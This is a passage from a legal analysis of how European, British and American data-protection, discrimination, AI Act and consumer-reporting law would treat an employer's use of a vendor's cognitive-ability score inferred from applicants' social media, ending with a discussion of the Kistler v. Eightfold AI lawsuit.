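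The New York audit also doesn't test whether the score predicts anything, and the city sets no minimum ratio for tools. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Colorado's 2024 statute would have been the broadest law. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

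The federal government may try to stop states from enforcing their own disparate-impact rules. Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides those rules. A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Title VII itself preserves state discrimination laws unless they require something that Title VII forbids. If the Supreme Court accepted the constitutional argument against disparate impact, that argument could apply to state laws too. For now, the National Law Review advises employers that operate in several states to follow the strictest of those states' rules.

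### Credit, housing and education

The same score could affect loans, tenancies and university places, where the right to sue varies. The right is most secure in housing, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In 2024 SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, agreed to pay about $2.3 million to settle such a claim without admitting liability. The right is less certain in credit, where it rests largely on regulatory text that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove in November 2025. Applicants to a university that ranked them by inferred ability would have the weakest federal claim. Under *Sandoval* they can't sue over disparate impact by race themselves, and the agencies that could act for them have been repealing the rules needed to do so.

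## European data-protection law and the AI Act

European data-protection law restricts who may compute a score at all, whereas American discrimination law mostly addresses a score's effect on groups after an employer has used it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It requires anyone who collects, combines or analyses information about identifiable people to have a legal basis for doing so, tell the people concerned, and be able to show that they comply.

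The Regulation covers the employer's hiring for its EU offices and a vendor based elsewhere that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. A single applicant can complain to a national regulator without showing that the score disadvantaged a group. The regulator can order the scoring to stop and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Is an inference personal data?

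The Regulation protects only personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An applicant's posts clearly qualify. The vendor might argue that its estimate doesn't, because the estimate came from its own software and not from the applicant.

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam four times and asked for his marked script. The examining body refused, and the Irish regulator agreed that a script wasn't personal data. The CJEU ruled that the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, provided that their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person.

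An inferred ability score meets all three of these alternative tests. Its content describes the applicant's ability, its purpose is to assess the applicant, and its effect is that the employer selects or rejects them. Information can also relate to several people at once. If the vendor fills gaps in an applicant's record with posts by friends, it is processing the friends' personal data too.

The vendor's best precedent is *YS and Others* (2014), which concerned people seeking residence permits in the Netherlands. Officials had written an analysis of how immigration law applied to each applicant. The CJEU held that the facts in these documents were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check and correct their data, which an applicant can't do with a legal analysis.

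An estimate of someone's ability is much closer to the examiner's comments in *Nowak* than to the interpretation of immigration law in *YS*, although an applicant can't easily check an ability estimate either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats inferences as personal data after *Nowak*, so a vendor would be unwise to rely on *YS*.

### A legal basis for reading old posts

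The Regulation lists six legal bases for processing personal data, three of which the employer might try. Consent is weak in hiring, because European regulators doubt that applicants can freely refuse a prospective employer. The employer could also argue that it is taking steps the applicant requested before signing a contract. But applicants who ask to be considered for a job have not asked the employer to read their Likes, and the CJEU interprets necessity for a contract strictly.

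The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests. The employer must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the applicant's interests and rights must not override it. Wanting capable staff is a lawful interest, but necessity is hard to show when an ordinary ability test is more accurate and intrudes less on private life. The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who joined a professional network might expect recruiters to read their profile, but few people who Liked a band at 17 expected an employer to estimate their intelligence from it.

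Purpose limitation requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. Compatibility depends on how closely the old and new purposes are related, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, how the reuse could affect them, and what safeguards exist. A social network that collected posts to show them to friends would struggle to justify selling them for job screening. A vendor that gathers posts itself needs its own legal basis even if the posts are public, and the GDPR generally requires it to tell applicants that it is processing their data, usually within a month.

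Purpose limitation conflicts with making the score more accurate. Posts from before ChatGPT are the most reliable samples of an applicant's own writing, but they are also the oldest, and the applicant may have written them as a child. Data minimisation limits companies to the data they need. Since accuracy levels off as posts accumulate, an employer would struggle to justify collecting an applicant's whole posting history.

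Building the model may be easier to justify than using it. The Regulation treats later processing for statistical purposes as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards exist. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether this exemption covers big-data analysis. Even if it does, the Regulation's explanatory recitals describe statistical results as not used for decisions about particular people, and ranking 1,000 named applicants is such a decision.

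### Can an estimate be inaccurate?

The Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In *Nowak*, the CJEU held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate can't use the right to correction to replace wrong answers, because they show what the candidate knew at the time. But a script would be inaccurate if it had been mixed up with someone else's, was missing pages or misrecorded the examiner's view.

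An applicant could therefore demand a correction if the vendor had confused them with someone else, as Humantic AI did with two people in the audit. It is less clear what they could do if the vendor read the right posts but misjudged their ability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* interprets *Nowak* as allowing people to correct the record of an assessment but not the assessment itself.

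*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which discusses Indian law, gives the example of a job applicant who agrees that their employment history is correct but disputes an employer's conclusion that it shows poor integrity. Correcting the history would not resolve that dispute.

An applicant could argue that the purpose of the score is to measure ability, so a score that mostly reflects schooling is inaccurate for that purpose. According to Wachter and Mittelstadt, the accuracy principle seems to apply only to the data that goes into a model. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, thought people could also rectify a prediction by supplying more information.

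Whether the estimate counts as inaccurate could depend on how the vendor words it. In the earlier example, the applicant's estimate was 106, with a 95% range of 79 to 133. If the applicant's ability is really 120, a report that gives the whole range is still correct, while one that gives only "ability: 106" overstates the vendor's certainty and is easier to call inaccurate.

### When the score becomes sensitive data

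Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. Cognitive ability isn't on the list, and neither are sex, age and income.

An ability score can still involve special categories of personal data. If the vendor infers from slow typing that someone has a cognitive impairment, that inference is health data. A very low score might also be health data if the employer took it as a sign of intellectual disability. Ethnicity is more likely to be revealed by the input data, such as Likes.

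The leading judgment on indirect disclosure is *OT* (C-184/20, 2022). Lithuania required certain heads of publicly funded bodies to publish declarations that could include their partner's name. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but together with the official's name it can reveal sexual orientation. The CJEU held that Article 9 covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

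Later rulings extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case against Meta, the CJEU held that the Article 9 ban applies even if the sensitive information is incorrect and the company wasn't looking for it. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders, it treated customers' orders as health data even though the medicines might have been for someone else. A vendor therefore can't escape Article 9 just by saying that its inferences are uncertain or that it wasn't trying to infer ethnicity.

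Taken literally, this approach could make almost all data sensitive, since even a surname or postcode can suggest ethnicity. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) traces part of the problem to inflated claims about AI. If a model could infer any trait from any data, separating sensitive from ordinary data would make little sense. But many such claims rest on correlations, with little explanation of why the data should reveal the trait. The CJEU hasn't said how strong a statistical link must be for data to count as sensitive. A vendor whose model never outputs ethnicity could argue that the Likes it uses don't reveal ethnicity until someone looks for it. An applicant would answer that the model can use ethnicity without naming it.

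If Article 9 applies, the vendor needs an exception. One is explicit consent, but in hiring this is open to the same doubts as ordinary consent. Another is for data that people have "manifestly made public". This exception might cover a public post in which someone states their religion, but it is unlikely to cover an ethnicity that a model infers from a hundred Likes.

### Decisions made by the score

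Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A vendor of cognitive-ability scores could argue that it only supplies a number and the employer decides.

The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

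The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On that basis, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency could avoid the rules, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition, so the scoring can be unlawful even if nobody objects.

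The inferred ability score fits this reasoning closely, because the employer follows the ranking without exception. Both the vendor's scoring and the employer's rejections would probably count as automated decisions. However, Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depended on how heavily banks were found to rely on the score. An employer whose recruiters read all 1,000 applications and often departed from the ranking could argue that Article 22 didn't apply. Having recruiters interview only the top 200 wouldn't support that argument, because software alone would still have rejected the other 800.

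Article 22 allows an automated decision in three situations:

- **The decision is necessary for a contract.** The Article 29 Working Party accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist. The employer has only 1,000 and could use an online test, so its claim to need this particular score is weak.
- **EU or national law authorises it.** The law must contain safeguards, and a general permission to recruit staff would not be enough.
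- **The applicant gives explicit consent.** The employer could make consent more genuine by offering an ordinary test, without penalty, to anyone who refused.

Under the first and third exceptions, applicants must also be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Under the recitals, companies should use appropriate statistical procedures, minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects. These requirements, which the CJEU cited in *SCHUFA*, give an applicant a better way to challenge a weak model than the accuracy principle does.

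### The right to an explanation

People subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

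The company must explain in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied and which personal data it used. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every calculation doesn't satisfy that duty. The CJEU suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, the vendor could tell an applicant that without three particular Likes they would have ranked 190th instead of 240th, and so made the top 200.

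A vendor that scores applicants with a regression on Likes can explain how it reached a score, although the reason may look absurd to the applicant. This is harder for a vendor that asks a language model for a rating, because the reasons the model generates may not describe the procedure it actually applied.

The vendor can't refuse to explain a score simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the vendor's interests against the applicant's. Applicants can also ask for the score itself, since it is their personal data. They can therefore discover a score that the employer never mentioned, but only if they think to ask.

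### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that these protections don't go far enough because European law gives people some control over the data a company collects about them but very little over how it evaluates them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker in practice.

They propose a right to reasonable inferences, which would apply to "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to justify three things:

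1. Why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. Why the inference is relevant to, and acceptable for, the decision.
3. Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an unreasonable inference and supply more information. The company would have to engage with the challenge but could keep its opinion. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a former German rule on credit scoring as a precedent because it required scientifically sound methods and relevant data.

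The employer would find it difficult to defend using Likes for bands and cosmetics shops to judge office workers, to show that ability matters in this job, and to disclose how little of the variation in ability its score explains. A rejected applicant could respond with the result of a supervised ability test, which would be stronger evidence than the score, but the employer could still decline to change its decision.

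*Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) objects that "reasonable" is hard to define and may be subjective, and that businesses should be free to draw even unreasonable inferences unless they infringe people's rights or break other laws. It prefers a right to negotiate with a human. The first objection is somewhat persuasive for a lender's guess about someone's character, but weaker for an ability score, because researchers can measure whether the score predicts ability and whether ability predicts job performance.

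A deeper objection is that inference doesn't violate privacy at all. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends the principle that anyone who obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it. That would let an employer draw conclusions from any public post it may read. People constantly draw such conclusions, and a law against thinking would be intolerable. But a company that scores thousands of people combines records no human would read together and acts on the result, so a rule about acting on the inference needn't restrict anyone's thoughts.

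Since 2019, the CJEU has provided part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted. *SCHUFA* extended Article 22 to companies that produce scores, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthened the right to an explanation. Their proposal would still go further, because it would require justification before anyone uses the score and would apply even if a human made the final decision.

### Pending changes to the Regulation

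In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of legal changes called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as amending the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the AI Act, among other laws, to cut compliance costs. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026. The GDPR amendments are still a proposal, so the GDPR rules described above remain in force.

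One proposed amendment would narrow the definition of personal data to information about people whom the company holding it can identify. This would hardly help the vendor, which needs applicants' names to match them to their accounts. Another would change Article 22 so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would help the employer more, but the employer would still have to explain why it needed a score based on Likes.

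National governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They chose to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They must now negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the governments' version would create massive loopholes for AI companies.

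### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans a few uses outright. Two of the bans could affect inferred scores.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or from their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It covers companies as well as governments.

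The inferred ability score comes close to the social scoring that the AI Act bans. The vendor evaluates years of social behaviour, predicts a personal characteristic, and causes people to lose jobs because of what they posted for friends. The employer would reply that the Act's recitals leave room for lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose, and that the Act regulates recruitment software instead of banning it. I expect regulators to accept that argument for a validated score based on professional profiles, but it is much less convincing for an unvalidated score based on holiday posts.

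The other ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Low cognitive ability alone isn't on that list. The system must also materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Ranking applicants doesn't distort their behaviour, so the employer's system probably falls outside this ban. A lender that used inferred scores to find people with cognitive impairments and push them towards ruinous loans could break the rule.

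### High-risk systems and the new dates

The Act classes AI systems for selecting job applicants, deciding admission to schools and universities, or evaluating what students have learned as high-risk. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people. The vendor's software profiles applicants because it automatically evaluates personal aspects of each one, so the exception can't apply.

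The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use relevant and representative data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. An employer using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants about its use.

These duties would give the employer information it now lacks, but they don't require the validation study that the American Uniform Guidelines call for. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't set a minimum correlation or require proof that the score predicts job performance. A vendor might satisfy the accuracy rule by honestly reporting how well its score predicts ability test results.

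Regulation 2026/1744, the AI part of the omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and also changed the deadline for the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new deadline for stand-alone systems, which include systems used in employment and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

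| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and exploiting vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Two new bans, on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

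Until December 2027, the employer's main constraints in Europe are the GDPR and discrimination law. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties may matter beyond that date, because the Act generally exempts private companies' systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A system launched in 2026 could therefore stay outside those duties if its design changes little.

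### Testing for bias with data the law restricts

A vendor can't tell whether its score disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing the ethnicity of some of the people it scores, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of that information. Testing for bias against disabled applicants raises the same problem, because Article 9 also covers health data. Testing for bias by sex or age is easier, since neither is a special category of data.

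The vendor would need to know the ethnicity of about 860 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap in the earlier example (selection rates of 22.7% and 17.3%) at the usual 5% significance level. To find out whether the model gives different scores to people with the same test result, the vendor would also need their test results.

The vendor could ask volunteers in a trial for explicit consent, which is more credible than consent from applicants who want a job, but people who agree may differ from people who don't. It could instead infer ethnicity from names, but that would mean processing sensitive data without consent, and errors in the guesses would tend to hide any gap between ethnic groups.

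Article 10(5) of the original AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must then limit reuse, protect and pseudonymise the data, control access, keep the data from other parties, delete the data after correcting the bias, and record why the data was needed.

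Article 10(5) lets vendors hold the data but doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. As first written, it also left out employers, who know which applicants they rejected and are often better placed to find a gap. The Commission proposed extending the permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a wider legal basis for certain bias-detection processing among the changes now in force. The remaining obstacle is mostly practical, since many European employers have never collected ethnic data and applicants may not trust them with it.

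### Indirect discrimination

The EU equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin, sex, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has no four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case.

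The necessity test is tougher on the employer than the third step of the American test, in which applicants must identify a better alternative. A European employer must show that it needed the score. It would struggle to show this for the version of the score with a large gap, because the score is only weakly related to job performance and better methods are available.

Applicants must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or why, but that a refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a pay system that employees couldn't understand. Once women had shown that they earned less on average, the court required the employer to prove that the system wasn't discriminatory. An employer that couldn't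 explain its vendor's scores would be in a similar position.

Low compensation is less of an obstacle to claims than in the United States. In 1997 the CJEU accepted that a country could cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination. That case involved open sex discrimination, and national rules vary, but even a fraction of that sum would make a claim more worthwhile.

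### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely British hiring. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so companies no longer need one of the three exceptions in Article 22 unless the decision uses special categories of data. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A British employer could therefore rank applicants by the score more easily than one in France, at least if the score involved no ethnic or health data.

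The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published an audit of AI recruitment tools in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name, often without the candidate's knowledge, and the regulator found such guesses too unreliable for monitoring bias. Some vendors had collected far more data than they needed and kept it indefinitely to build databases of possible candidates.

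The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination in terms close to those of EU law. In *Essop* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a skills test that Home Office staff had to pass for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, although the employer could still try to justify the test. Applicants challenging an inferred score would therefore not need to show which Likes or posts had produced the disparity.

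Disabled applicants have further protection, as *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) illustrates. Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied for a trainee post that required a multiple-choice test of judgment. She asked to give short written answers instead, but the employer refused and she narrowly failed. She won her claims for indirect discrimination and failure to make a reasonable adjustment. Applicants who don't know that an employer is scoring them can't request an adjustment.

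## American privacy and consumer-reporting law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal laws protect particular records, such as medical, bank and school files, but none covers Likes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a vendor that lied about its score's accuracy. Beyond that, an applicant's rights over an inferred score depend on where they live and who produced the score.

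California gives its residents rights over the score itself. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 applies only if an outside company supplied the score, so an employer that built and ran its own model would have no obligations to applicants under the act.

### California's definition of an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses above a certain size, including any with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. Since 2023 it has fully protected job applicants. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including their "intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". Blanke (2022) notes that this was the first American statute to include inferences. In Europe, applicants have to rely on the CJEU's reading of a general definition of personal data.

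The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concludes that people's right to know what a business holds about them covers inferences that the business generated itself, under two conditions. According to WilmerHale's summary, *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022), the business must have derived the inference from personal information and must use it to create a profile of the person. A shop that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel isn't creating a profile, but an employer that buys an ability score has no use for it except to profile the person.

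The right also covers inferences that a business obtained from someone else, as Morrison Foerster's *California AG Issues First CCPA Opinion* (2022) explains. An applicant could therefore ask both the employer and the vendor for the score. The vendor may keep its algorithm secret, but according to Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022), it can't withhold the inference merely by asserting a trade secret. Courts don't have to follow the attorney general's opinion, though they usually give such opinions weight.

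The vendor's best argument is that the Act exempts publicly available information. In 2019 the California Legislature's *CA AB874* limited this exemption to government records. The attorney general concluded that a business must disclose an inference drawn from such records, though it needn't disclose the records themselves. Voters have since widened the exemption to cover information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, which includes many posts. A vendor could now argue that public posts aren't personal information, so inferences from them aren't either.

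The attorney general's reasoning still weakens that argument, because the attorney general treats the inference as new information about the person, whatever its source. The vendor would also have used the name and email address on the application to find the right accounts, and those details aren't public posts. Likes that an applicant showed only to friends fall outside the exemption.

Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The business may consider whether the disputed information is objective or subjective, which gives a vendor grounds to defend an estimate. The Act's right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information collected from the person, which excludes inferences.

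A separate California law helps residents more if the vendor is a data broker, a business that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, brokers have had to act on a single deletion request that a resident makes through a state website. The request should cover inferences too, but the exemption for public information also applies.

### California's rules on automated decisions

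The state's privacy agency has written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in hiring, lending, housing, education and health care. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. From then on, an employer that uses such technology to hire Californians must:

- tell them before using it, and explain what it is for;
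- let them opt out, unless an exception applies;
- explain on request how the technology processed their information and how the employer used the result.

The rules cover the employer's ranking because software alone rejects 800 people. To fall outside them, the employer would need a person who understands the score, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. At ten minutes per application, reviewing all 1,000 would take that person about 167 hours.

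Under one exception, an employer can refuse the opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. American privacy rules don't usually make a privacy right depend on validity. The employer has no study of job performance, so it couldn't show that the score works. It could still refuse the opt-out by offering every rejected applicant an appeal to a person with authority to reverse the decision.

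The rules also require businesses to write risk assessments for some activities. The deadline is 31 December 2027 for activities that began before 2026 and are continuing. One listed activity is inferring applicants' intelligence, ability or aptitude by systematically observing them as applicants. This fits software that logs keystrokes during an online interview better than a model that reads old holiday posts. The ranking would need an assessment anyway, because it is an automated hiring decision.

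### Other states

About twenty states have general privacy statutes, most of them modelled on Virginia's 2021 statute. Typically, residents can opt out of profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the statutes list employment opportunities among those effects. But Virginia's statute doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, and Colorado's privacy statute excludes job applicants, leaving them to the state's new AI statute. A Virginian could therefore opt out if a landlord used the inferred score but probably not if an employer did.

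Minnesota goes further for the decisions its statute covers. Since July 2025, residents have had the right to question the result of profiling, learn why they got it and what they could have done to get a different result, and see the data used. If the data were wrong, they can have the decision made again. Connecticut added similar rights in July 2026. Both states exclude people acting in an employment context, so these rights help tenants more than job applicants.

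### When a score becomes a consumer report

Congress passed the FCRA to control companies that compiled files on people and sold them to lenders, insurers and employers. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced it, described one company's files on 45 million people, which covered their drinking, marital quarrels and reputations and drew mostly on conversations with neighbours. The Act therefore covers far more than credit histories. The table compares its definitions with the employer's case.

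| What the Act covers | The inferred ability score |
|---|---|
| A company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people for a fee | The vendor gathers Likes and posts and calculates a score from them |
| It does so to supply reports to third parties | It sells the scores to employers |
| The information bears on credit, character, reputation, "personal characteristics" or way of life | Cognitive ability is a personal characteristic |
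| Someone uses it, or expects to, in deciding eligibility for credit, insurance or employment | The employer uses it to select applicants |

The FTC has applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to online profiles. In 2012 Spokeo, which compiled profiles from social networks and other sources and marketed them to recruiters, paid $800,000 to settle the FTC's claim that it was a consumer reporting agency. Spokeo had told users that it wasn't one, but the FTC considered the disclaimer insufficient.

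The main precedent for software companies is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Lenders used software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae to check whether the company would buy a loan, and the software wrongly treated a couple's earlier home sale as a foreclosure. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Fannie Mae had only supplied a tool that the lenders used to assemble and evaluate the information. The employer's vendor is in a weaker position than Fannie Mae because it finds the posts and runs the model itself.

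In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also enforces the Act, issued guidance saying that a developer could count as a reporting agency if it used data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including public sources and other employers. That reading would easily cover the vendor, but the Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. Judges can still read the statute the same way, but without the guidance to support them.

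### What the employer and the vendor would owe

If the score is a consumer report, the parties would have to take these steps in order:

1. The employer tells each applicant, in a document containing nothing else, that it may obtain a report, and gets written permission.
2. The employer certifies to the vendor that it has done this, and that it will follow the later steps and discrimination law.
3. Before rejecting anyone because of the score, the employer gives them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights.
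4. After rejecting them, it names the vendor and tells them they can get a free copy and dispute the report's accuracy.
5. If an applicant disputes the report, the vendor investigates, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify.

Under these rules the employer would have to send up to 800 applicants copies of their reports before rejecting them. These copies matter because applicants may not be able to get their scores from the vendor. Reporting agencies must show people their files on request, but the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors", and an ability estimate is arguably a predictor.

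The timing favours the employer because the Act sets no fixed wait between giving applicants a copy of the report and rejecting them. Employers commonly allow about five business days, so an applicant could win a dispute on the thirtieth day and find that someone else had already started the job.

For jobs paying under $75,000 a year, the Act also bars agencies from reporting most adverse information more than seven years old. If a vendor preferred posts from before ChatGPT because applicants wrote them unaided, more of those posts would pass the seven-year limit each year. The vendor might argue that a misspelt caption isn't adverse information, even though it lowers the applicant's score.

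### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Two job applicants are now testing whether the Act covers AI scores. Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, and Sruti Bhaumik has managed projects for more than ten years. Both applied for jobs through web pages run by Eightfold AI, a California company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Neither got an interview, and Bhaumik received one automated rejection two days after applying to Microsoft.

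In their complaint of 20 January 2026 in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that Eightfold combines what applicants submit with the employer's own records and data from outside sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow. They also allege that it collected applicants' social media profiles, location data and records of internet and device activity, but they do so "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe this but can't yet prove it.

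Eightfold turns the data into a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and employers can sort applicants by it. The complaint reconstructs the method from a post by one of Eightfold's engineers:

- A language model converts the résumé and the job description into embeddings, so that similar jobs with different titles count as similar.
- The software adds features such as overlapping skills, career progression, and resemblance to the hiring manager and to successful employees.
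- A further model combines these into a prediction, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes.

According to Eightfold's marketing, the outcomes include who got interviews, offers or jobs. A model trained on them partly predicts employers' choices, which are not the same as job performance. The "likelihood of success" in the complaint could therefore mean success in getting hired.

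Kistler and Bhaumik also quote Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists inferences reflecting an applicant's "intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes" among the data the company collects. This is weaker evidence that Eightfold infers ability than it seems, because the phrase matches California's definition of personal information word for word, and companies often copy the statutory categories into their policies. The Match Score compares a person with a particular job and isn't presented as a measure of intelligence.

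The lawsuit is about procedure. Kistler and Bhaumik claim that Eightfold supplied reports without getting the required certifications from employers or telling employers their duties, and that applicants never had a chance to see or correct the reports. They bring similar claims under a 1975 California law on investigative reports and the state's unfair competition law. They don't claim that their scores were inaccurate, which would be hard to do without having seen them.

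Eightfold denies the claims. Its spokesman told Kulp (*Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, 2026) that the company uses "data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" and doesn't scrape social media. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA doesn't regulate software that analyses what applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

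Polenberg (2026), in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, makes the fullest public case for that view. Polenberg, a lawyer who represents businesses, would ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran. If the employer did all of these, Polenberg argues, the developer is no more a reporting agency than a company that sells database software. Polenberg wants legislatures, not courts, to fill any gap in the law.

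These are sensible questions, but the answers may not favour Eightfold. If it adds data from LinkedIn and from other employers' applicants, as Kistler and Bhaumik allege, the employer didn't gather all the data. Polenberg also argues that software only responds when someone activates it, but credit bureaus also produce a report when a lender asks for one.

The employer's vendor would find Polenberg's questions harder to answer than Eightfold would, because it collects all its information itself, from sources that applicants never mentioned. The vendor has also never dealt with the applicants, so it couldn't use the Act's exemption for a company's own "transactions or experiences" with a person, which *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* raises as a possible defence for Eightfold.

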